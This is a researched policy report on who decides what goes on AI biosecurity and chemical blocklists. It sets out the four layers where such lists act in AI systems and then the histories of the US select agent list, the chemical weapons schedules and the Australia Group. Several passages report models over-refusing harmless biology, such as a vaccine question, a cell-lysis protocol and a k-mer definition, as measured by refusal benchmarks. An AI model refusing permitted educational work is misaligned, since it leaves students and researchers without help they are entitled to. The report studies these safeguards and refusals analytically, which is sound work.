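# Who decides which agents, topics and techniques go on AI misuse blocklists

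## What a blocklist does inside an AI system

AI developers try to keep their models from helping anyone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers. One tool for this is a blocklist, a set of named items or described topics that the developer does not want the system to help with. An entry might be a virus, a chemical, a person, a field of research or a laboratory method. Governments already keep lists of such things for purposes like regulating laboratories and controlling exports, and some AI filters borrow from those lists. Other filters follow rules that the developers wrote themselves.

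A student revising for an exam might ask a chatbot a harmless question about how the Ebola vaccine works. Ebola virus is a select agent, one of the organisms and toxins whose possession, use and transfer US law regulates by name. The student wants only information that is in textbooks, but a list with Ebola on it could still affect the reply in four places: the text the model learned from, the training that taught it to refuse, a separate filter on the conversation, and a check on who is asking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the industry body of the large AI developers, covers all four.

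### Four places where a list can act

In data exclusion, the developer scans the training text before the model is trained and leaves out whatever matches the blocklist. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this openly with a set of mid-sized research models in *Deep Ignorance*. They had another language model extract technical keywords from 15,231 papers related to biological threats and then recheck each keyword, which produced a list of 6,178 terms. They took none of the terms from an official list. Any document containing two or more of the terms counted as a match. The strictest version deleted every match, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In milder versions, a classifier rechecked some or all of the matches.

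A random sample of those terms includes "filoviruses" (the family Ebola belongs to), "memory b cells" and "inactivated vaccine". A textbook chapter on Ebola vaccines would have trouble avoiding two of the three, so the strict version would probably have removed the text the student needs. The harm to the student may still be small. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and their filtered models could still work with biology that a user supplied, so a student who pasted in the chapter could get help with it. Because users can supply material this way, they also want other layers of defence.

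Refusal training comes after the model has learned from its text. Developers collect example requests with the replies they would like, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. Further training then rewards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. The examples are based on a refusal specification, the written rules on what to decline. If those rules mention Ebola, some of the examples will too. But the model doesn't look the word up in the rules when the student's question arrives. It relies on a learned tendency, which may differ from what the people who wrote the rules intended.

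A model may learn to treat "banned" as a stand-in for "dangerous". *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a project from a single hackathon weekend, offers weak evidence of this. Its test panel included compounds that are not toxic but that US drug law puts in its most restricted class. Some models refused questions about these compounds more often than questions about hazardous biology, which suggests that refusals followed legal status and notoriety more than danger. The evidence is weak because the experiment was small and ran on consumer hardware.

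A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and can block them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic built one for its model Claude Fable 5. Staff write a "constitution" of rules separating allowed from blocked content and use it to produce training examples. When the classifier flags a biology question, the system sends the question to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill, and notifies the user. This is called a fallback. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so at launch the student would very likely have got the weaker model's answer. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, and ordinary educational questions should now mostly reach Fable 5.

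According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifier checks files, web search results and stored memory as well as the question. A lecture handout that the student attached could trigger a block even if the question alone would not.

It can be hard for a student to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter outside it, and a developer can shift refusals from one to the other. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 542 biology prompts to 52 models and repeated the test on four of them in July 2026. None of the refusals from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came from an outside filter in the original run, but almost all of them did in July.

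The last place a blocklist can apply is the identity check, which doesn't depend on what the user asks. Some developers compare a user's location with lists of sanctioned countries and block anyone who matches. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such lists correspond only loosely to actual threats. Developers can also use identity to give some users more access. Under trusted access, a developer loosens its filters for vetted users, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* points life-science organisations to a verification programme of this sort. A university laboratory might qualify, but a student at home would not.

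Researchers have also tried to make what a model knows depend on who is using it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports an experiment, run with the research company AE Studio, in which virology knowledge collects in a removable part of the model. The developer could keep that part for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and is not sure it ever will.

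### Dual-use knowledge and the two kinds of error

All of these filters face the same difficulty because much biology is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. For instance, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic gives another example, the blood pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on toxic components of snake venom.

A false positive is a harmless request that a filter blocks, like the student's question about the vaccine. A false negative is a harmful request that it lets through, such as one for help obtaining a dangerous pathogen. Some false positives result from a developer's policy rather than a malfunction. Anthropic's classifier, for example, has a "safety margin", a band of questions that the company blocks even though they are very likely harmless. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), another test of biology refusals,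 notes that each developer may set its threshold differently.

Two ratios describe how a filter performs:

- Recall is the share of targeted cases that the filter catches: true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false negatives).
- Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct: true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false positives).

O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught about 98% of the documents it targeted (its recall). On one test set, 58% of the documents it flagged were correct matches (its precision). On a second set, which added ordinary web pages, precision fell to 44% and recall hardly changed.

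That drop matters because precision depends on how much harmless material the filter checks. In an invented example, 100 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is below 1%. A filter can do very well in lab tests and still mostly flag people like the student.

### Names, topics and techniques

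Each blocklist entry names an agent (such as Ebola virus), a topic (such as virology) or a technique (such as a way of altering viruses).

Names are the easiest to handle, since a computer only has to look for a string of letters. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding weapons-related text in Anthropic's training data, and matching against a list of harmful names required the least computation. Adding the list to a trained classifier did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names.

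An agent's name also reveals little about what someone wants or how dangerous the answer would be. Nurses, historians and people planning an attack can all type "Ebola". *BioTIER* therefore records each prompt's risk level separately from the agent's name. It also tags agents on the US select agent list or the list of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls. The harmless tier includes general or widely known facts about risky subjects, which Marshall and colleagues think a model should never refuse. Some of the hazardous prompts deliberately name no agent. A filter that relied on names alone would block harmless prompts that name a listed agent and miss hazardous prompts that name none.

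Marshall and colleagues suggest a narrower use for the official lists. A developer could keep material on select agents restricted even for verified researchers who have access to other dual-use biology. Their results also give weak evidence, from a single prompt, that names affect what models do. Of the 398 prompts that they think models should refuse for ordinary users, only ten were consistently refused by all 52 models. Nine of those came from the highest-risk tier, and the one from the dual-use tier concerned a select agent.

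Blocking by topic catches requests that a list of names would miss, but it also catches many that it isn't meant to. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's blog post, describes asking several models for a report on a chemical treatment that breaks open human cells in patient samples, a step towards identifying the microbes in them. The request named no pathogen. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four openly downloadable models answered. The researcher had earlier seen a Claude model refuse to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence of a fixed length) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. This is one person's experience, but matching against a list of organisms cannot explain it.

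Techniques are closer to the real danger, because knowing how to do something matters more than knowing its name. They are also hard to separate from ordinary work. The published sample from the *Deep Ignorance* list includes "bioinformatics" and "taq dna polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories everywhere use to copy DNA. O'Brien and colleagues tried to limit false positives by requiring two matches per document and dropping terms that appeared mostly in general biology papers.

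### The list-maker, the developer and the user

A refusal usually involves three parties. In the student's case, the US health and agriculture departments maintain the select agent list to regulate laboratories that hold the organisms. A developer that adopted the list would instead be using it to decide which questions people may ask. The student who is refused may not know that a list was involved.

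The student also has little recourse. Anthropic offers a "Send feedback" button for Fable 5 and says that reports help it narrow the safeguards. As of September 2026, it also charges for biology requests that its classifiers stop before any output appears. It says this charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

Because the parties are separate, the same questions are worth asking of every list. Who decides what goes on it, and by what criterion? How do entries change, and can they be removed by review or on petition (delisting)? Can only the bodies that the list originally regulated appeal, or can the person who got the refusal appeal too? Does any documented AI system use the list?

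A language model picked the terms for the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, following the researchers' instructions. Part of the criterion was that at least 40% of a term's occurrences had to be in the threat-related papers. Deleting a term from the list later would not change a model already trained on the filtered text. There was no appeals process, as expected for a research project.

Filters on live products can change much faster. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of the benchmark by SecureBio, the biosecurity group that created it. Between early October and early November 2026, most models held steady, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. A student who got a refusal in October might have got an answer in November from nominally the same model.

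### Which borrowing is documented

Some AI systems are documented as borrowing from official lists, but for others this is only assumed. Sanctions screening is a documented example. The Frontier Model Forum notes that at least one of its member firms, though not all, includes it in a published safety framework.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a set of indicators for telling worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones, and Anthropic turned them into a classifier. On several hundred artificial test prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries with no false positives. On real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East, and a later review step had to clear them. The agency drew up the indicators to sort conversations rather than handing over an existing legal list, so this is more an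 example of government help with a filter than of an old list being reused.

Less is documented for biology, because most developers have not published their refusal specifications. Chen and colleagues compiled their list of harmful names themselves and did not name their sources. OpenAI has written that it reused existing filters to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge from an open model's training data, but it did not describe what those filters contain. O'Brien and colleagues found other large developers similarly vague, and their co-author Stella Biderman told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive". GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that there is no agreed way to judge whether the safeguards work.

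An overlap between what a model refuses and what the official lists contain is weak evidence that the refusals are based on those lists. The *Deep Ignorance* list includes the virus family that Ebola belongs to, but that entry came from research papers. If a filter blocks questions about Ebola, the name may have come from the select agent list or from the scientific literature.

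## The United States select agent list

The select agent list goes back to a 1995 criminal case, in which a court convicted a microbiologist of mail and wire fraud for misrepresenting the reasons for buying three vials of plague bacteria. The charge was fraud because people could still obtain such organisms legally and without much trouble. According to the Federal Select Agent Program (2025), the joint government programme that now runs the list, Congress responded in 1996 with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. The section required the US health department to list the organisms and toxins that could threaten public health, register laboratories and set rules for transfers between them. The department gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Pathogen Security*, an article on such laws, also connects them with the nerve gas attack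 on the Tokyo subway and the Oklahoma City bombing, both in 1995.

In 2001, anthrax attacks through the US mail killed five people. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed that year, barred certain kinds of people from access to listed agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 is the legal basis of today's list. It also made the agriculture department responsible for listing threats to animals, plants and the products made from them, which the department does through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

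The Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025) combines the two departments' entries into one list of 63. The health department alone regulates 36, and the agriculture department alone regulates 19 (13 that affect animals and six that affect plants). Both departments regulate the other eight, called "overlap" agents, which threaten both people and livestock and include the anthrax bacterium.

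The list was once longer than it is now. It grew from 46 entries in 1996 to 79 by 2008, according to *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025). In 2010 President Obama ordered the departments to rank the agents by risk and consider shortening the list, and by 2012 they had cut it to 66.

### What the law covers and what it leaves out

A laboratory must register before it can possess, use or transfer a listed agent. In 2024, 230 organisations were registered, about a third of them academic. Everyone who works with the agents has to pass an FBI security check. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded 8,902 active checks, 18 denials of access and 196 inspections in 2024. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the programme can refer cases for civil or criminal penalties.

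These rules all concern physical material. They don't restrict reading or asking about a virus, so a student who asks a chatbot how the Ebola vaccine works doesn't have to register anything.

Even for material, the rules have exceptions. The departments can exclude weakened (attenuated) strains and inactive forms of toxins. Small amounts of toxins are exempt, and in 2024 CDC doubled the exempt amount for one toxin after studying government models of possible attacks. Monkeypox virus is on the list, but CDC has exempted one of its two variants since 2012. A diagnostic laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample is also exempt if it secures the sample, reports it and destroys it.

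An AI filter that copied only the names would lose all of these exceptions. It would also need updating when names change. In 2024 CDC replaced "Ebola virus" with *Ebolavirus*, the name of the whole group of related viruses, and it considered renaming the monkeypox entry but decided not to. A filter that matches text needs both the old and new names, because most writing about an agent uses the old ones.

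The list also leaves out things that a biosecurity filter might be expected to catch. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, explains that the rules cover some genetic material, such as material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, but stop at whole genomes. They therefore miss sequences of concern, which DNA suppliers check for because these sequences could contribute to harm. The list can also miss novel organisms. In *Sequence based classification of Select Agents*, Eddy presented a National Research Council study's finding that the regulations are meant to restrict access to known agents. The departments can list an engineered organism in advance, as they did in 2021 for certain hybrids of the two SARS coronaviruses, but only if they have thought of it and can describe it.

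Some developers have used the list anyway. The makers of ESM3-open, an open protein model, used it to decide which sequences to leave out of the training data.

### How an agent gets on the list

The 2002 Act sets the criteria. For the health department they are:

- the effect of exposure on human health;
- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people;
- whether effective treatments and vaccines are available;
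- anything else the health secretary considers appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people.

CDC divided these into 15 factors for its latest review, published in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. The factors include the fatality rate, stability in air, ease of production and the burden on hospitals.

The agriculture department's criteria are similar, but in 2018 Congress added a requirement to consider whether listing an agent would seriously harm research into the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of leaving the agent off the list. The health department's criteria don't include this requirement, although the last one is broad enough to allow the same considerations. So for the 36 agents that only the health department regulates, including Ebola, the statute does not require anyone to consider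 how a listing would harm research. A developer that uses the list as a blocklist adopts the departments' decisions without any assessment of the harm that refusals would do, which the departments had no reason to consider.

Experts from across the government advise on each agent. CDC consults the Intragovernmental Select Agents and Toxins Technical Advisory Committee, and APHIS has an agricultural counterpart. The departments publish their proposals, invite public comments, and respond to them when they issue the final rule. By law they must review and republish the list at least every two years.

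Since 2012 the list has had an upper level, Tier 1, for agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the greatest potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. The departments assessed candidates against 20 criteria and chose 13 agents. Tier 1 now has 15, including *Ebolavirus*. Laboratories that hold a Tier 1 agent need extra physical barriers and a plan for a fast security response. Their staff are continually assessed for suitability and, as part of this, are expected to report worrying changes in colleagues.

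### The removals of 2024, step by step

The most recent revision began on 17 March 2020, when both departments asked in published notices which agents might be removed from the list. The dockets, or public files, are numbered 2020-0024 at CDC and 2019-0018 at APHIS. Together, the notices listed ten candidates. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause brucellosis in livestock and sometimes in people who handle infected animals.

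The Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2020) records 221 comments on the APHIS notice, which were due by 18 May. CDC received 335 comments, of which 325 supported removing at least one *Brucella* species. Of those 325, 286 concerned only *Brucella abortus*, the species best known in cattle. These commenters wanted better livestock vaccines and tests and thought the rules hindered work on them.

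The few objections mostly concerned laboratory staff. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), its formal proposal, reports a commenter's point that clinical laboratories report more accidental infections with *Brucella* than with anything else. The commenter expected hospitals to stop reporting such exposures if the bacteria came off the list. CDC replied that the illness is easy to recognise and treat, seldom kills and very rarely spreads between people. That answers the question of whether *Brucella* is a severe threat to the public, but it doesn't say much about whether the reports would continue. (The proposal counts four comments in favour of keeping *Brucella*, while the final rule counts two.)

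CDC's advisory committee reviewed the comments in seven meetings between June and December 2020. The formal proposals were published more than three years later, on 30 January 2024, and were open for comment until 1 April. By then, few commenters opposed the removals. All 37 comments to CDC that discussed *Brucella* favoured removing it from the list. APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), the agriculture department's final rule, reports 55 comments in favour of removing one or more of the species and two against. One opponent believed that *B. abortus* was not a real disease but a pretext for killing bison. APHIS answered that it is a documented disease of cattle and bison.

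Both final rules appeared on 17 December 2024. The departments had postponed a set of more contentious changes to laboratory rules, which CDC said was partly to avoid delay. Five agents came off the list on 16 January 2025, four years and ten months after the first notices. APHIS noted that it had started the review within two years of finishing the previous one.

The agencies' reasons varied by agent:

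- **Three *Brucella* species.** Even without treatment, brucellosis kills only about 1–2% of people identified with it, and antibiotics work. APHIS added that modern farming limits its spread between herds and that the rules had held back research.
- **African horse sickness virus.** The disease is often fatal to horses, but it doesn't pass directly from one to another. It needs particular insects to carry it, which makes it a poor weapon, and vaccines exist abroad.
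- **A fungus-like plant pathogen.** It survives and reproduces only in its host plant and is hard to produce and spread. The single comment on it supported removal.

In the horse sickness case, an objector pointed to the high death rate and the lack of a vaccine in the United States. APHIS conceded both points but removed the virus anyway, explaining that another legal criterion is whether an agent "is likely to be used as a bioterrorism agent". It would therefore be a mistake to design a filter that treats unlisted agents as harmless.

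Delisting also does not end all oversight. The recommended laboratory safety level for *Brucella* stayed the same, and moving the bacteria still requires a permit. APHIS also relied on guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH may soon replace those guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, as its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes.

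Public support helped get *Brucella* removed from the list, but CDC does not always follow the majority of comments. Nine of the ten comments on Nipah virus opposed moving it up to Tier 1, but CDC did so anyway, citing its high fatality rate and its ability to spread between people. CDC had also proposed taking the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin out of Tier 1 while leaving the toxin itself there. Nine commenters agreed, and three objected that separate rules for the toxin and its source would be confusing. CDC wrote that the bacteria "do not meet the standard of Tier 1" but kept them there because separate rules would be awkward to follow and enforce.

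This is a sensible way to run an inspection programme, but it misleads anyone who reads the tier as a measure of danger, as an AI developer might when deciding which agents to filter most strictly. CDC itself says that at least one entry is in the tier for administrative convenience.

The programme still put the number of agents at 63 in December 2025. A proposal published in September 2026 would change how people report listed agents that turn up unexpectedly, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary from a training company. The proposal would not change which agents are listed. CDC has promised to reconsider monkeypox virus in its next review, after three commenters asked it to remove the regulated variant from the list.

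### No marked way out

Ranchers, state vets and researchers gave the *Brucella* case organised support, and APHIS acknowledges that many organisations had been asking for the change for years. It is much less clear how an agent without such backing would come off the list. Wells and colleagues looked for the steps by which an agent leaves Tier 1 or the whole list, and found none that were clearly defined and public. Both changes to Tier 1's membership since 2012 were additions.

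They compare the list with two other US government lists. Drug schedules are also hard to change, although the published criteria have made some changes possible. The endangered species list is closer to what they want. Any interested person can petition to add a species, and the wildlife agency uses the same criteria to remove species as to add them. Changes to the select agent list have usually been proposed by the government. Outsiders can suggest agents in their comments. When one suggested a strain of influenza in 2024, CDC replied only that it would keep assessing the list.

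Wells and colleagues credit the 2024 revision with setting out its criteria more clearly. They also welcome recent papers on statistical methods for these decisions, a literature that includes *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* (2022). But they complain that nobody outside government can tell in advance what evidence would be enough. A vaccine developer, for instance, can't find out how effective a vaccine would have to be for the agent to move down a tier.

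To see what the tiers reflect in practice, they reviewed the literature on every listed agent and compared the two levels. Some of what they found:

| | Tier 1 | Rest of the list |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment has been developed | 73.3% | 12.5% |
| A vaccine has been developed | 73.3% | 37.5% |
| Passes from host to host | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Someone has tried to make a weapon of it | 80.0% | 52.1% |
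| Average death rate if untreated | 48.4% | 24.0% |

The first two rows show that Tier 1 agents are much more likely to have treatments and vaccines, even though the availability of these is supposed to count against listing. One explanation is that the choice of Tier 1 agents depends heavily on past weapons programmes, regardless of later medical progress. Wells and colleagues think this keeps some agents listed for longer than the risk warrants, and give the plague bacterium as a likely example. But governments also fund treatments for the agents they fear most, so treatments may exist because an agent is notorious. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, and the percentages are rough because Tier 1 has only 15 agents.

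Their larger argument is that listing perpetuates itself. Listing makes an agent expensive to study, so fewer laboratories study it. Knowledge and countermeasures then develop slowly, and the agent stays on the list because the risk has not gone down. Their own table seems to conflict with this, because the most heavily regulated agents have the most treatments. But it doesn't refute the argument, since nobody knows how many treatments there would have been under lighter rules. Comparing research before and after the rules changed would test it.

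### What the rules did to research

A team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University (Dias et al., 2010) compared the number of scientific papers on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. According to CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the main finding was that the laws had not stifled the research but had made it more expensive. The numbers of papers, researchers and collaborating organisations all rose.

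But output per dollar fell. Each million dollars of US funding corresponded to 17 papers on anthrax before the laws and three afterwards. For Ebola, the figure fell from 14 to six, while for a comparison organism it didn't change, according to Discover's *Study: Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive*. Casman said all the researchers the team spoke to complained about paperwork.

The comparison figure didn't change, so science in general had probably not become more expensive. But the rules may not explain the whole drop. The anthrax attacks made biological defence a priority, and if money for these two pathogens arrived faster than laboratories could turn it into papers, output per dollar would have fallen whatever the rules were. The cost increase is probably real, but a factor of five or six is better read as an upper estimate of the regulations' effect.

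APHIS gives more specific examples in its case for delisting *Brucella*. The rules had in effect prohibited vaccine trials in which infected and vaccinated animals mix, as they would in a herd. Few couriers would carry listed agents, so shipping was too expensive for many laboratories and they shared fewer samples. APHIS also says that research increased and public information improved after the fungus that causes Valley fever came off the list in 2012. APHIS gave these reasons for a decision it had already made, but they describe how listing hinders research, which counts of papers can't show.

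The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman made the general case against such lists in *Microbial threat lists* (2010), published the same year as the Casman study. They accept that the select agent list had two useful aims, restricting access to dangerous organisms and letting prosecutors charge people who hold them without registering. But they object to lists organised around the names of microbes, and argue that such lists may leave society more vulnerable to biological attack. If the rules discourage work on vaccines and treatments, the country is less prepared for an outbreak or an attack.

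A commenter on the 2024 proposal similarly objected that a list can't cover engineered or unknown agents and that the programme should grade risks instead. CDC replied that the statute requires it to keep a list, but that it might consider adding more tiers. An AI developer has no such obligation. It can write rules about what a user is asking for and how much an answer would help, so the strongest legal reason for relying on a list of names doesn't apply.

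The stronger reasons for a list are practical. A laboratory manager can check whether anything in a freezer needs registering, and an inspector can verify the answer. Holding a listed agent without registration is now a violation in itself, whereas prosecutors in 1995 had to rely on a fraud charge. The Federal Select Agent Program also cites its record since 2003 of no confirmed thefts from registered organisations, no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness among the public from work in regulated laboratories.

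This is a good record, but it is hard to know how much of it is due to the list. Wells and colleagues note that no mechanism exists to measure whether the rules reduce the risk of misuse, and thefts and deaths might have been rare without them. The record also covers only registered laboratories. Learn Laws reports that since 2003 people have found listed agents at least 100 times in places not registered to hold them, sometimes left by a former colleague and sometimes under an obsolete name.

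## Chemical weapons schedules and export control lists

The best-known official lists of dangerous chemicals are the three schedules in an annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the treaty's inspections. Export control lists name goods, software and technology that may need a licence to leave a country, and some cover organisms as well as chemicals.

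Inspectors use the chemical weapons schedules to decide which factories to monitor, and companies use export control lists to check when they need permission to export. Both were written for these purposes, but they resemble ready-made AI blocklists, and at least one AI system has used both.

### The three schedules

Countries place a chemical in a schedule by weighing its danger against its peaceful uses. The guidelines for doing so are in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. In outline, they and the rules that follow from a listing look like this:

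| | Grounds for listing | Peaceful use | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Someone has developed or used it as a weapon, or it closely resembles a listed weapon | Little or none | The strictest declarations and inspections, and a limit of one tonne per country |
| Schedule 2 | It poses a significant risk as a weapon or as an ingredient | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Declarations above a threshold of between 1 kg and 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
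| Schedule 3 | Someone has produced or used it as a weapon, or it is important for making one | Industry may make it in bulk | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year, and possible inspection above 200 |

According to the UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals*, Schedule 3 lists 17 chemicals, and a factory that makes 20 tonnes of one of them in a year has nothing to declare. Manufacturers use some of these chemicals to make plastics, and farmers use one to treat soil. A filter that treated the three schedules alike would put a manufacturer or farmer asking about these chemicals in the same category as someone asking about nerve agents.

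The schedules have fewer than 50 entries in total, but some entries describe a whole family of related chemicals. According to NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's index contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that countries declared between 1997 and 2023. So a developer can't just copy the schedules into a filter that matches names. Someone has to work out which substances each family contains, and even the OPCW's index lists only those that countries have declared.

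### A ban that does not depend on the lists

The treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

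The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons applies whether or not a chemical is on a schedule. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. No schedule included it at the time, but Chemistry World points out that the attack still broke the treaty. The use of chlorine as a weapon in Syria also broke it, and chlorine is still not on any schedule.

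Tear gas is an even clearer case. The treaty defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is not on any schedule and whose irritating effects soon wear off. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. In a statement by their chair, the countries of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls, condemned the confirmed use of tear gas on the battlefield in Ukraine (Australia Group (2026)).

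The schedules therefore direct declarations and inspections to the chemicals where they are most useful, rather than defining what the treaty forbids. A filter that matched only the schedules would let through every question about chlorine, including one about attacking people with it. Adding chlorine to the list would also block harmless questions, such as those about swimming pools.

A developer could borrow the treaty's purpose criterion instead of its schedules and write rules about what a user is trying to do. This would follow the treaty more closely, but purpose is harder to judge in a chat than in a factory. An inspector can compare the amount of a chemical on a site with the owner's account of what it is for, while a chatbot usually has only a few sentences from a stranger who may be lying. The request itself is some evidence, because a question about treating chlorine exposure calls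 for different details from one about causing it.

### The additions of 2019

Only a member country can propose a change to the schedules. The proposal goes to the OPCW's director-general, who assesses it and circulates it to all members. The Executive Council, a rotating group of 41 members, then recommends adopting or rejecting it. If no member objects within 90 days, the recommendation is adopted. If any member objects, the conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the members.

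The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) confirms that members first amended the chemical weapons schedules in 2019, after 22 years, by adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. Therefore, no chemical had been removed from the schedules before then.

The Salisbury attack prompted the change. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The Executive Council agreed to it on 14 January 2019, as Sanders-Zakre (2019) reported for the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group. Russia had made a separate proposal. On 9 April, just inside the 90-day limit, Russia objected to the Council's decision on the first proposal and Burundi objected to the decision on Russia's, so both went to the conference. According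 to CBW Events (2019), which publishes daily reports from these meetings, Russia then offered changes to the disputed part of its proposal, and the United States and the United Kingdom responded favourably.

The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. Russia had dropped its opposition once the other countries accepted its additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and, according to Costanzi Research, brought Novichoks and another group of nerve agents, the carbamates, under the treaty's declaration and inspection rules.

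The listing took effect 27 months after the attack. Few proposals will have the same advantages, which included a notorious crime, laboratory confirmation by the OPCW and, in the end, no opponents, so another chemical could easily take longer. The delay did limited damage to the treaty because using a Novichok as a weapon was illegal throughout. But a filter based only on the schedules would have missed the Salisbury poison until June 2020.

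### The Australia Group

The Australia Group began in 1985, after a United Nations investigation into chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war. Brockmann (2025) recounts in *The Australia Group at 40* that the investigation traced ingredients and equipment to suppliers in several western countries. Fifteen countries responded by coordinating their export controls, and the group extended these controls to biological weapons in 1991. The group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Australia chairs it permanently and runs its small secretariat. The newest member is India, which joined in 2018. Russia and China do not take part.

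The Australia Group has no treaty, and its members "do not undertake any legally binding obligations", according to the group's *Introduction*. Each member decides for itself whether to grant an export licence. The members share a set of guidelines and five lists, which cover chemical ingredients, chemical equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The ingredient list has 89 chemicals, according to the group's *Activities*.

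Changes to the lists usually start with government experts. Technical specialists discuss new developments, and licensing and policy officials consider proposals at the group's Implementation Meeting. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an addition or removal. Between meetings the group sometimes uses a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

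The Australia Group publishes four factors that members consider when they add, change or remove an entry:

- whether anyone has used, made or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons;
- whether it has significant potential for such use;
- whether controlling it would hinder the spread or production of these weapons;
- whether the control would be practical to run and enforce.

Members may also consider other factors. AI developers could usefully copy the third factor, which is whether a control would achieve anything. The named criteria for US select agents are about how dangerous an agent is, but the Australia Group also considers whether controlling it would be effective. Developers could ask the same about a refusal. For example, refusing to repeat a fact found in standard textbooks would hinder almost nobody.

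The Australia Group publishes the lists, the factors, the guidelines and a yearly statement by the chair, but it keeps its deliberations confidential and has no procedure for public comments. Members revised both the lists and the factors in June 2024, but the new versions were not yet on the group's website when Export Compliance Daily published *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists Talks Enforcement* (2024).

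The Australia Group has said little publicly about why it removed lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which house mice carry, from its export control list in March 2026. It was the 27th virus in the *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2023). In the 2026 edition, that entry reads "Item removed March 2026", with no reason given. The chair's statement in June explained that year's updates only as a response to "the changing threat landscape". By contrast, the US government published its reasons for removing *Brucella* from its select agent list, along with its replies to objectors.

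The group has a practical reason for secrecy, since its members share intelligence about who is trying to buy what. But countries outside the group also use its lists. Albania and Montenegro formally committed to following them in 2025 without gaining a vote. Brockmann describes the group's attempts to shed its image as a secret, cartel-like club, and the UN resolutions China has put forward criticizing such arrangements. If an AI developer borrowed the lists, they would also apply to its users, who have no say in them either.

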